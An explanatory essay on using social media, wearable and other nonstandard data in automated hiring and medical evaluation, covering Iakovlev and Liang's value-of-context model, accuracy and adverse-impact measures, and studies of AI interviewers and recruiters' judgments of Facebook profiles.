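# Social Media, Wearable and Other Unconventional Data in Automated Hiring and Medical Evaluation

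## What nonstandard covariates are and how they enter an automated evaluation

In an automated evaluation, software uses recorded facts about a person to predict something about them, such as how well an applicant would do a job or whether a patient has a heart condition. Many of these systems use information that interviewers and doctors have long relied on, such as résumés, exam results, symptoms and blood tests. Some use newer kinds of data, which economists call nonstandard covariates. Michelle (2026), in *Employers Are Using AI To Screen Job Seekers' Online Presence*, reported that more employers now have AI analyse applicants' public online activity before making an offer. In medicine, *Multimodal Wearable Biosensing Meets Multidomain AI* (2026) outlines a path to software that would combine signals from body-worn sensors with a patient's health records to advise on care.

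A covariate, or input, is a recorded fact about a person that an evaluator uses to predict something else about them. The software often predicts something slightly different from what the evaluator cares about. A hiring model's target, the outcome it predicts, must be something that someone recorded for past employees. Rieke and Bogen (2018), in *Help Wanted*, an examination of hiring software, describe employers who judge the quality of a hire by performance reviews, output, promotions or discipline, and many who use tenure because length of stay is easy to count. One employer that wanted longer tenure found that distance from work predicted it better than any other variable, but this doesn't show whether people who live nearby are better at the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, draws on US civil rights law for a question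 to ask about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A medical model's target can also differ from what the evaluator cares about. The target may be a diagnosis code in a hospital record, and a sick patient whom nobody tested has no code.

The distinction between standard and nonstandard covariates comes from *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024), which presents an economic model comparing human evaluators with algorithms. Its theorems concern when a large fixed set of inputs beats a few inputs chosen to suit the person. For a job interview, its standard covariates include work history, education, college grades and the coding languages an applicant knows. Its nonstandard ones include followers, posts and likes, sleep and activity data from a wearable device, and hobbies such as reading or extreme sports. For a medical prediction, its standard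 covariates are symptoms, earlier diagnoses, family history, lab tests and scans, and its nonstandard ones are religious practices, genetic data, wearable data and finances.

A covariate is nonstandard if people know little about how it relates to the outcome. It need not be intrusive, digital or irrelevant. Iakovlev and Liang illustrate this with grade point average (GPA) and follower counts. If people know that a higher GPA goes with better performance at work but don't know what a large following predicts, then GPA is standard and the follower count is nonstandard.

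This ignorance can be defined mathematically. Each person has *n* yes-or-no covariates and a type *y*, which is what the evaluator wants to know, such as ability or the severity of an illness. The type is a function of the covariates, *y* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Suppose an applicant's standard covariates are fixed and she has only two nonstandard ones, whether she has many followers and whether she is a keen reader. There are four possible combinations, each with a value of *y*. The assumption, called exchangeability, is that her beliefs about the four values stay the same however those values are shuffled among the combinations. She has no more reason to expect the best workers among well-followed readers than among obscure non-readers. If she thinks that having many followers is even a slightly favorable sign, the assumption no longer holds. Exchangeability restricts only her prior beliefs,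 so the true *f* may still depend on follower counts alone.

An input can therefore become standard. If researchers linked follower counts to later sales figures at many firms, and the relation held up, follower counts would become a standard input like GPA. Whether an input is standard also depends on the outcome being predicted, since the same fact can be well understood for one purpose and poorly understood for another. Iakovlev and Liang give the case of a patient who lived near Chernobyl at the time of the 1986 disaster and knows that this raises the chance of a thyroid condition. Few medical forms cover this, but its effect is well understood. Inputs can be slow to become standard. *From Genomics to Precision Cardiology* (2026) relays a judgement that most heart-disease models that use AI or combine several kinds of molecular data are still at the proof-of-concept stage, with limited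 validation on outside data.

In the formal model, a covariate is nonstandard when the person being evaluated doesn't know what it predicts. But a software vendor with ten thousand employee records might know quite well what follower counts predict, even if applicants have no idea. Other people can't easily check that private knowledge, so a more useful test is whether the input has an established track record in the evaluation at hand.

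### From a record to a decision

Two invented people serve as examples: an applicant for a sales job at a software firm, and a 60-year-old man who wears a smartwatch and has told his doctor about palpitations.

The first step is collecting the data. The applicant uploads a résumé and fills in a form, and a screening company then copies her public posts and follower count, perhaps without her knowledge. The patient has a blood test and an electrocardiogram, and agrees to share six months of data from his watch. *Multimodal AI in Biomedicine* (2025) lists air quality, sleep, diet and social interactions among the things that wearable technologies can cover.

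A person or program must then match the data to the right individual. The applicant may share her name with a dozen other people, and if the screening company picks the wrong account, every later step will still run normally, but on a stranger's posts. Identity is less of a concern for the patient, because the watch is on his own wrist. The harder task is combining the watch data with his other health records, which, as *FKG-MM* (2026) notes, are frequently fragmented and lack a standard structure.

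Next, software turns the raw material into features, which are numbers that a model can use. A year of posts might become posts per week, the share of posts about work, and a score for how cheerful the wording is. Someone has to choose these features, and each leaves out most of what was in the posts. A good feature can also combine sources. *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data* (2022) gives the example of a heart rate that changes abruptly without any activity. A racing pulse by itself could come from climbing stairs, but if a motion sensor shows that the wearer is sitting still, it may point to a heart problem. The review found that few studies combined signals this way and called that a missed opportunity.

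The features go into a model, which returns a score. The applicant might get 3.5 out of 5 for likely success, and the patient a 12% probability of an irregular heart rhythm. Engineers first fit the model to data from people whose outcomes they knew, adjusting it until its predictions came close to those outcomes.

A score affects an applicant or a patient only through the action someone attaches to it. Rieke and Bogen describe hiring as a series of small decisions, in which predictive tools rarely make the final offer but often automate rejections, many of them early in the process. If the firm interviews only people who score 4 or more, our applicant is rejected before anyone reads her form. Even if she had passed the cutoff, recruiters might have read too much into her place in a ranked list, treating small differences in score as more meaningful than they are. The patient's 12% goes to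 his doctor, who can order a longer heart recording to check it. The doctor can therefore discover a false alarm, but the firm can't learn whether it was wrong to reject the applicant, because it never sees her sell software.

### Submitted, gathered and inferred

The inputs in these two stories reached the evaluator by different routes. The applicant submitted her résumé, but the screening company gathered her posts without asking. If its software then labeled her an extrovert, that label would be an inference, or a guess based on the other data. *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* sorts data in a similar way, by how strongly it is tied to the person. Received data, such as a survey answer or a social network post, has the strongest tie. Observed data, such as steps per day, GPS coordinates or purchase history, comes next, followed by derived data, such as a credit ratio. Inferred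 data, such as life expectancy or the risk of future illness, has the weakest tie.

European data protection authorities have drawn this line for wearables. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016) interpret a person's right under EU law to obtain their data and take it elsewhere. According to the IAPP's *European Commission, experts uneasy over WP29 data portability interpretation*, the right covers the heartbeat that a device records but not the health profile that a company infers from it. The man could therefore take his pulse readings to another service, but the right would not cover the 12%.

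The route by which data enters an evaluation depends on who receives it. Someone who writes a social media post for friends has submitted it to the network, but not to an employer whose software copies it two years later. The route also changes if wearable data passes from a doctor to an insurer. Companies and applicants may disagree about which route the data took. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a lawsuit against a maker of hiring software, the plaintiffs allege that the company collected social media profiles, location data and device activity without applicants' knowledge. According to Fortune (2026), Eightfold says its tool works on data people shared intentionally.

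Inferred traits deserve the most suspicion of the three because they look like facts once they are in a database. The labels at issue in the Eightfold case include "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). If a second model uses such a label as a covariate, it carries forward any mistakes the first model made in inferring it.

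### Measuring accuracy and selection

Correlation is the simplest measure of whether an input predicts anything. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Suppose five employees post 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a week, and their managers rate them 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3. For each employee, we multiply the difference from the average number of posts by the difference from the average rating. The products add up to 3. The largest total these two sets of numbers could produce is 10, so the correlation is 0.3. Employees who post more tend to get somewhat better ratings, but with only five employees the pattern could easily be luck.

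When the outcome is yes or no, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two patients with a heart condition scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick patient scores higher in five, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged even though the probabilities would be badly off.

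The usefulness of a nonstandard covariate depends on how much it improves prediction over the data the evaluator already had. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity. A follower count might reach an AUC of 0.60 alone but still be nearly useless if adding it to the résumé data raises the model's AUC only from 0.70 to 0.71.

An AUC also doesn't specify the cut-off score for acting, which determines the errors. With a cut-off of 0.7, the model above misses the sick patient who scored 0.4, a false negative. With a cut-off of 0.35, it catches both sick patients but also flags the healthy one who scored 0.6, a false positive. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the condition, and flags 40 of the sick and 95 of the 950 healthy. It has found 80% of the cases and cleared 90% of the healthy, but only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are correct.

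In hiring, a false positive is a recruit who turns out badly, which harms the employer. A false negative is a capable person the firm turned away, which mostly harms the applicant, so an employer with many candidates has little reason to worry about false negatives. In medicine, both errors mainly harm the patient, through a missed illness or through needless tests and fear.

These figures don't measure whether a tool rejects one group more often than another. Adverse impact is a markedly lower selection rate for one group under a rule that does not mention the group. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has a rule of thumb for it called the four-fifths rule, set out in guidelines from 1978. Federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC,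 2024). If 100 of 200 men and 35 of 100 women pass a screen, their selection rates are 50% and 35%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70, which fails the rule. If 42 women passed, the ratio would be 0.84, which would normally satisfy it.

The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are tiny. If three of five men and two of five women are selected, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.67, but selecting one more woman would have closed the gap. The rule also doesn't measure accuracy, so a fair lottery would tend to pass it despite having an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

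The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in selection tools that use AI. The agency has since moved to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed November 2026 as the projected date for final action on the interpretive part and stressed that the underlying statute would not change. Employers and courts can keep comparing selection rates whether or not the guidelines are withdrawn, since the comparison is simple arithmetic.

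### What applicants and patients want

Iakovlev and Liang write down two kinds of payoff, and the difference between them affects nearly every question about nonstandard data. In the first, the person's payoff rises with the evaluation, as it usually does for someone who wants a job, a loan or a promotion. In the second, which usually fits a patient, the payoff is −(*ŷ* − *y*)², where *ŷ* is the evaluation and *y* the truth, so any error hurts, and large errors hurt much more than small ones. If the truth is 5 on a ten-point scale, an applicant would be happy with an 8 and unhappy with a 2. A patient whose illness has a true severity of 5 would have a payoff of −9 in either case, because an 8 would lead to treatment he does not need and a 2 would lead to his not getting treatment he needs.

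A patient has good reason to tell his doctor how much he drinks and how badly he sleeps, but a job applicant has good reason not to tell an employer. Doctor and patient generally both want an accurate diagnosis, and a covariate that improves the diagnosis can help every patient who supplies it. An employer also wants an accurate evaluation, but the applicant wants the job. When candidates are ranked for a single post, a covariate that makes the ranking more accurate moves one candidate up only by moving another down.

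Job applicants usually want a favourable score and patients usually want an accurate one, but there are exceptions. An applicant who talks her way into a job she cannot do may regret it. The more serious exceptions are medical, because other people can use an accurate health prediction for purposes that the patient does not share. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds and fifteen patients could ration the beds by predicted survival, and an insurer could set a premium by predicted illness. The patient then wants a favourable score, whether or not it is accurate, and the sleep record he gave his doctor in good faith may count against him. The Center for Digital Democracy (2016) warned that many of the harms from wearable health data are likely to fall disproportionately on the sickest, the poorest and the least educated. These people also have a great deal to gain from an accurate diagnosis,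 which can draw on the same data.

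## When more data makes an evaluation more accurate, and what a conversation can add

Extra data improves a diagnosis only if the evaluator can use it well. An ideal predictor, who knows exactly how often the outcome occurs among people with any set of facts, can ignore a useless input and will make smaller errors on average with an informative one.

Suppose half of the patients with a certain complaint have an irregular heart rhythm, so a doctor's best prediction for each of them is 50%. If the condition counts as 1 and its absence as 0, and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, every patient has an error of 0.5², or 0.25. Now suppose the patients' watch records divide them into two equal groups, one in which 70% have the condition and one in which 30% do. For the first group the doctor predicts 70%, which is off by 0.3 for patients with the condition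 and by 0.7 for those without it, so the average error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The average is the same in the second group, so using the watch records reduces the average error from 0.25 to 0.21.

The general rule, with *p* for the old prediction, *q* for the new one and E for an average over everyone, is

E(*y* − *p*)² = E(*y* − *q*)² + E(*q* − *p*)²

The last term is the average variance of the updated prediction, which measures how far the new fact tends to move it. Here the watch record moves every prediction by 0.2, and 0.2² is 0.04, which equals the drop in average error from 0.25 to 0.21. A square can't be negative, so a new fact can't raise an ideal predictor's average error.

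This guarantee applies only to the average error. For a sick man whose watch record puts him in the 30% group, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.49, and three in ten patients see a similar increase.

A better prediction may also leave every decision unchanged. If the doctor orders a longer heart recording for every patient above 25%, she orders one for everyone, with or without the watch data, because both groups are above that threshold. The data would be useful with a threshold of 40%, which suits a doctor who counts a missed case as 3 units of harm and a needless test as 2. Testing everyone then causes an average harm of 0.5 × 2 = 1 per patient. With the watch data, she tests only the 70% group, for an average harm of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and leaves the 30% group untested, for an average harm of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The average over both groups is 0.75, a quarter less than when she tests everyone. The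 AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.7 under either threshold, so a new input should not be judged by its AUC alone.

### Why real models can get worse

The ideal predictor uses the true percentages, but a real model has to estimate them from past records, and each new input divides those records into smaller groups. This matters most for weak inputs. For example, one might split the 50% patients into groups of 52% and 48%. Using it would reduce even an ideal predictor's average error by only 0.02², or 0.0004. A hospital that estimates one rate from *n* records adds about 0.25/*n* to its average error, while estimating two rates from half the records each adds about 0.5/*n*. With fewer than about 620 records, the extra 0.25/*n* exceeds the gain, so the hospital would on average predict better by ignoring the input, even though it is informative.

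Ten yes-or-no inputs sort people into 1,024 possible groups. Engineers avoid estimating a separate rate for each group by assuming some pattern, for instance that every input adds a fixed amount to the score. The model then needs far fewer records, but it will be wrong wherever the pattern doesn't hold.

Overfitting is the related problem of treating chance patterns as real ones. A firm with 40 past salespeople might extract 200 features from their posts. Even if none of the features was related to sales, about ten would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. A model that used those ten would fit the 40 salespeople well but add noise to the next applicant's score. The standard defence is to test a model on people whose records were not used to build it.

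That defence fails if the people being evaluated differ from those in the original data. A heart model fitted to people who bought their own smartwatches may be less accurate for older patients who borrowed one from a clinic, and a follower count may stop predicting sales once applicants learn that it helps. Collecting more of the same data won't fix either problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a relation that no longer holds.

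### A long form against a short conversation

Iakovlev and Liang set these estimation problems aside and compare two ways of gathering facts. One is a "black box" algorithm that takes in many covariates, the same ones for everyone. The other is a human evaluator who takes in fewer but can choose them for each person, as a doctor does when she bases her next question on the patient's last answer.

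Both evaluators see all of the standard covariates. The black box also sees a fixed set of nonstandard covariates, amounting to a share α_b of all *n* covariates, while the human sees nonstandard covariates amounting to at most a smaller share, α_h. Each evaluator then averages the type *y* over every possible person who matches the covariates it has seen. For example, if three yes-or-no covariates are unseen, the evaluator averages over eight possible people.

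A real conversation is hard to model, so Iakovlev and Liang give the human the benefit of the doubt. They assume that she ends up with whichever permitted set of facts is best for the person. Write *U*(*H*) for the person's payoff when the evaluator knows the standard covariates plus a set *H* of nonstandard ones, and *U*(∅) for the payoff when she knows only the standard ones. The value of context is

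*v* = max *U*(*H*) − *U*(∅)

where the maximum runs over all sets *H* of at most α_h*n* nonstandard facts. It is the most the person could gain from a well-chosen conversation.

The value of context can be large when one fact reverses the meaning of another. A resting pulse of 45 is normal in an endurance athlete but may point to a problem with the heart's electrical system in a man who never exercises. In the paper's abstract version, *x*₁ is a standard covariate and 99 others are nonstandard. The type is *c* if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal and −*c* if they differ. An evaluator who sees only *x*₁ = 1 can't tell whether the type is *c* or −*c*, so her estimate is 0. If the person's payoff is the evaluation, telling her that *x*₂ = 1 raises it from 0 to *c*. No other single fact would change it. If the type depends on *x*₁ alone, the value of context is zero, because nothing the person could add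 would change the estimate.

A person who doesn't know *f*, the function from covariates to type, can't tell which of these situations she is in. Iakovlev and Liang therefore average over her beliefs, about which they make two assumptions. The first is exchangeability, defined earlier, which means she has no idea which combinations of nonstandard facts are good news. The second is constant unpredictability, which means that as the number of covariates *n* grows, people have more ways to describe her, but her beliefs about the spread of possible types stay the same. If every added covariate were an independent clue, a long enough list would reveal everyone's type, but Iakovlev and Liang point out that credit and healthcare algorithms use millions of covariates and still leave a lot of uncertainty.

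Theorem 1 is that, under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of covariates grows.

This is surprising because a longer list also gives the person many more ways to choose what to reveal. In a small example that helps explain it, a coin toss decides whether each possible combination of facts belongs to a good worker (1) or a bad one (0). Two nonstandard facts give four combinations, so the tosses can fall in sixteen equally likely ways. An applicant who may reveal one fact, and always makes the best choice, gets an average evaluation of about 0.66, compared with 0.5 if she reveals nothing.

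If she has 20 facts and may reveal up to ten, she can choose from more than 600,000 selections. But each full selection leaves ten facts unknown, so the evaluator averages over 1,024 possible people. An average of 1,024 coin tosses typically lands within about 0.016 of one half, and even the best of 600,000 such averages should beat one half by no more than about 0.08. With 40 facts and up to 20 revealed, she has over 600 billion selections, but the evaluator now averages over more than a million possible people for each full selection, and the expected gain from the best one falls below 0.004.

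Iakovlev and Liang show that the expected maximum of the value of context across all people also goes to zero, so even the person who benefits most from context can't expect to gain much. This might matter to a hospital that worries about being sued by a single patient its software misjudged. The result also holds if the evaluator takes into account that people choose what to disclose.

### Who should prefer which evaluator

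More information spreads evaluations out without changing their average. In the heart example, everyone starts at 50%, and more information moves half of them to 70% and half to 30%. Whether a person should welcome this depends on whether her payoff is convex or concave in her evaluation.

For a patient who cares about accuracy and whose type is yes or no, the expected payoff from an evaluation *ŷ* is *ŷ*² − *ŷ*. This is −0.25 at 50% and −0.21 at both 30% and 70%, so he is better off with an evaluation that could be either 30% or 70% than with one that is always 50%. The payoff curves the other way for a worker who dislikes risk and whose wage equals her score. If her payoff is the square root of her wage, a certain 50 is worth 7.07 to her, while an even chance of 30 or 70 is worth 6.92.

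Theorem 2 applies this to the choice of evaluator when there are enough covariates and the payoff curves sharply enough relative to its slope. People with the patient's kind of payoff (convex) should then prefer the black box, even if the human would have learned the facts most favourable to them. People with the worker's kind (concave) should prefer the human, even if she would have learned the facts least favourable to them. The paper's example of the risk-averse worker, Example 12, cites part (a) of the theorem for this second conclusion, but should cite part (b).

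In the second case, the human evaluator has an advantage because she learns less about each person, not because of insight or sympathy. Her evaluations stay closer to the average, which suits people who fear a low score more than they hope for a high one.

In hiring, though, the first thing at stake is often an interview rather than pay. The sales applicant from the earlier example scored 3.5, and the firm interviews only people with 4 or more. If the firm learns nothing else about her, she will not get an interview. If it learns something that is equally likely to move her score to 4.5 or 2.5, she has an even chance of getting one. She should want the extra data however cautious she is about money, while an applicant with a 4.1 should want the firm to collect no more. Their payoff jumps at the cut-off and is flat elsewhere, so neither part of the theorem applies.

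In the paper's illustration, the human sees 10% of the covariates and the black box sees 90%. The result is then supposed to hold from 14 covariates, although the formula as printed already holds from about 12. Both numbers look too small, because the proof bounds the best of many evaluations using their variance when it should use the standard deviation. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and is much larger when both are tiny. Theorem 1 still holds, because the standard deviation also shrinks to zero. Theorem 2 needs a wider gap between the evaluators than the one stated in the paper. When the human sees 10% of the covariates, the corrected argument works only if the black box sees more than 55%, and the 10%-against-90% illustration holds from about 30 covariates. With a narrower gap, a person who can pick flattering facts may do better with the human.

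### Where the result weakens

Theorem 1 depends on people not knowing the effects of the facts they could reveal, but they often do know the effects of what they bring up in conversation. The patient who lived near Chernobyl knows that his doctor should hear about it. Iakovlev and Liang consider a similar case in which a single fact with a known effect determines whether the type lies between −1 and 0 or between 0 and 1. Revealing it moves the estimate from 0 to one half, however many other covariates there are. Once the patient has told the doctor everything whose effect he knows, the theorem applies again, and he shouldn't expect much from revealing the rest.

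The theorem can also fail if only a few facts matter and there is time to tell them all. An applicant who is sure that ten nonstandard facts determine how well she would do the job may gain a great deal from an interview that covers all ten. If there are too many relevant facts for one conversation, the theorem holds again. It also fails when people know that every covariate points in the same direction. In one of the paper's examples, the evaluator's estimate starts at 0.25, and revealing a tenth of the covariates, all favourable, raises it to 0.275 no matter how long the full list is.

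These exceptions probably include most of what doctors and good interviewers talk about. A doctor asks whether palpitations come on after coffee because she already knows what the answer would imply, so she isn't choosing at random from a thousand facts of unknown meaning. The theorem bears more directly on facts such as follower counts and sleep scores, which few people would think to raise. A problem can also become an exception over time. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of software that diagnoses from scan features that nobody can interpret. No short conversation could replace it today, but if researchers later identified and named the features that matter, a handful of them might contain all the useful information.

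The black box's advantage is also less impressive than it first appears. Under exchangeability, two people who differ in one nonstandard fact may be no more alike than two strangers. In the coin-toss version, an algorithm with 90 of 100 covariates still averages over 1,024 possible people, which lowers its expected squared error by only about 0.1%. The human, with ten covariates, does far worse, but both evaluations are nearly useless. Real models do better because people with similar facts are often alike. For example, a patient with a pulse of 81 is usually a lot like one with a pulse of 80.

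The model also assumes that both evaluators know *f* perfectly. Ninety yes-or-no facts have about 10²⁷ combinations, and no company has records for more than a tiny fraction of them, so the overfitting described above would affect the black box much more than the human. The model also omits biased targets and assigns no value to an explanation, which a rejected applicant or a frightened patient might want as much as accuracy.

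People may overrate the explanations they get from humans. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge) traces reluctance to use medical AI partly to the feeling that algorithms are black boxes and partly to the mistaken belief that human medical decisions are easy to understand. A patient who trusts his doctor because he can follow her reasoning may understand it less well than he thinks.

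### Patients who feel that software would overlook them

Many patients believe that their own case is special and that a machine would miss this. In effect, they believe that the value of context is high. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) studied this belief in a series of experiments. Participants were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. They were also less sensitive to differences in performance between automated providers than between human ones.

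Longoni and colleagues propose that people resist medical AI because of "uniqueness neglect", the worry that software is less able than a human to take account of their particular characteristics and circumstances. They found stronger resistance among people who saw themselves as more unique. The worry had no effect when they described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

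The second of these conditions fits poorly with the patients' view, because software that overlooked what is particular about people would overlook it in strangers too. The first makes it hard to treat the worry as evidence about accuracy, because describing the software as personalised was enough to remove it. A hospital could therefore win patients over with that description, whether or not the software asked them any new questions.

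The resistance is not absolute, either. In the same data, people clearly preferred the automated provider when they knew that it outperformed the human. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied to critics in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed otherwise, and that people weigh their dislike of AI against cost and performance. That seems about right for a patient who wants an accurate diagnosis. He might reasonably accept the software, as long as someone also asks him the Chernobyl question.

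### Interviewers that are software

Software can now hold a conversation and choose each question based on the last answer, so an algorithm no longer has to use the same inputs for everyone. Iakovlev and Liang anticipated this. In their view, the theorems would then compare data gathered in advance with data gathered in conversation, and a person who cares about accuracy should still prefer a model trained on many covariates to a conversation with ChatGPT that reveals fewer.

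The largest test of AI interviewers took place in call-centre hiring in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. They randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining eligible applicants choose between the two. The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions tailored to the applicant. Everyone who finished the interview then took a standardised test, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

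Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. A larger share also started work (6.62% against 5.63%) and was still employed a month later (5.42% against 4.62%). The extra offers apparently didn't go to worse workers. About 82% of those who started in each group lasted the month, and in a later version of the study Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

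In the transcripts, the AI covered 6.78 topics on average and the recruiters 5.53. Half of the AI interviews reached ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. In their 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel call the AI's method "adaptive standardization", meaning that its interviews were more consistent across applicants while still responding to what each one said. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from getting through the list with more applicants, which fits the idea that breadth matters more than clever selection.

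It is weak support for the theorem, though. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They gave those applicants higher interview scores, but put less weight on the scores and more on the language test. They also ended far more of their own interviews early, because the applicant lived too far away or failed some other requirement, which lowers the topic count but is a sensible way to adapt a conversation. Of the AI's interviews, 5% ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine and 7% because the system failed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, cautions that the findings have limited reach because they come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. In a Chicago Booth article, Jabarian himself says that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

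In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) measured what an AI interview adds to a résumé. They studied a platform whose AI asks an opening question about each skill a job needs, then generates follow-ups based on the candidate's answers. Using past data on 4,372 candidates, they compared a model that used conventional information with one that also used the interview report. They tested both models on candidates whose records hadn't been used to build them. The report added a lot of incremental validity, especially for junior candidates, whose résumés were less predictive. It raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others.

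They also ran an experiment in which all 1,108 candidates completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the report. Of the candidates those recruiters shortlisted, 46% passed a final interview with a manager who didn't know which recruiter had picked them, compared with 29% for recruiters who had only résumés and a résumé score. The difference of 17.5 points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true difference could be anywhere from very small to twice as large. Part of the benefit came from checking claims. In a second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill, such as the programming language JavaScript, that they couldn't demonstrate at all. An outside developer who reviewed 60 transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of such ratings.

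The study measured whether recruits passed another interview, and nobody measured how well they then did the job. Two of the researchers also work for the company that runs the platform. More important for the comparison with Iakovlev and Liang, Aka and colleagues compared an adaptive interview with no interview, so the benefit may come mostly from asking about JavaScript at all rather than from the follow-up questions.

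Fixed questions can predict employment well. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had applicants for American technology jobs record answers to preset questions with no interviewer present, then had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the recordings. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' of whether applicants were employed, and at what level, twelve months later. Recruiters tended to let the first answer influence how they scored the rest, and their scores varied with the time of day. The study measured success anywhere in the labour market, which may not match success in the advertised job, but is an outcome from outside the interview. A cleaner test of adaptive questioning would have the same AI ask one group tailored questions and another group the same number of fixed ones, which none of these three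 studies did.

Even so, software that can converse removes the model's central trade-off between the black box's many inputs and the doctor's few well-chosen ones. A human interviewer has to choose a few questions because she can't take in thousands of facts, but a program could read six months of the patient's watch data and then ask him what he was doing at 3 a.m. on the night his pulse jumped.

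The main limit is then the time and patience of the person answering. About three quarters of the applicants whom Aka and colleagues invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview never completed it. Avery and colleagues found that requiring a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by around 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview with a person, and that it deterred many of the most qualified. An employer may therefore learn more about the applicants who stay but lose good candidates without knowing it.

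In the Philippine experiment, 78% of the applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up work on the same partnership, which found that offering the choice helped firms and highly skilled applicants but left less experienced applicants worse off than if the firm had assigned them an interviewer.

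## What social media, photographs and sensors predict about job applicants

Aka, Avery and their colleagues found that people's answers to questions about work can predict how they will fare. Posts, photographs and sensor records come from other parts of life, and their value to an employer depends on whether they predict job performance. The most direct test so far used human readers.

For *Social Media for Selection?* (2016), Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues saved the Facebook profiles of 416 students at a large university in the southeastern United States who were close to graduating and looking for work. Then 86 recruiters from various organisations each rated about five profiles, without seeing résumés, for general suitability and ten qualities such as dependability, intelligence and work ethic. About a year later, the researchers asked the students about their jobs and obtained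 performance ratings from 142 of their supervisors.

The recruiters' ratings did not predict performance. Their correlations with the supervisors' ratings were slightly negative (−0.13 to −0.04), but chance could explain this. The correlations with students' plans to leave their jobs (−0.05 to 0.00) and with actually leaving (−0.01 to 0.01) were even closer to zero. The result for actual leaving is weak evidence, because only about 4% of the students, roughly a dozen people, had left.

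The supervisors' ratings were generous, averaging 6.65 for basic duties on what was evidently a seven-point scale, but other measures still predicted them to some extent. Students' self-reported scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, correlated 0.26 with the ratings for basic duties, and a short questionnaire about confidence in one's own abilities correlated 0.30. Together, the standard measures (test scores, grades and several personality questionnaires) explained 16% of the variation in those ratings. Adding the Facebook ratings raised this to 18%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The rise came mainly from a negative weight on the Facebook ratings, so an employer could have benefited from them only by favouring students whom recruiters rated lower.

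Recruiters also rated women as more suitable than men, and White students as more suitable than Black or Hispanic students, by about a third of a standard deviation in each case. A firm that screened on such ratings would risk adverse impact without gaining accuracy.

### Whether the fault lies in the profiles or the readers

Mönke and Schäpers (2022), in *Too early to call*, describe two conditions for judging an applicant accurately from a profile. The profile has to contain signs of the quality the employer cares about, and the reader has to pick out those signs and ignore the rest. Software might pick them out better than a recruiter, but only if the profile contains them.

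The recruiters' judgments were unreliable. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues had a second recruiter rate 90 of the students, agreement on suitability was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect. Unreliable ratings lower any correlation with performance, multiplying it by the square root of the reliability, here about 0.48. If the average rating from a large panel of recruiters had a correlation of 0.25 with performance, one recruiter's rating would have a correlation of only about 0.12.

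Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020), in *What's on job seekers' social media sites?*, coded the public Facebook pages of 266 American job seekers aged 17 to 76. Every page revealed gender and race, 59% revealed sexual orientation and 41% religion. About half contained profanity, and a quarter showed or suggested drinking. Education appeared on 57% and work experience on 41%, but both would be on a résumé anyway. Only 5% mentioned job-related training or skills.

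Next they compared the content of 140 students' pages with the ratings that 39 recruiters had given them. Recruiters marked students down for profanity, drug use, sexual content and violence, and up for good writing and job-related skills. Volunteering and sports made no difference. The ratings also correlated with some personal facts, such as gender and religion. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study by Becton and colleagues, which coded 146 undergraduates' pages for swearing, drink and drugs. It found no relation between this content and the misconduct at work that the students admitted to. Admissions are an imperfect measure of misconduct, but the study gives no evidence that penalising profanity helps.

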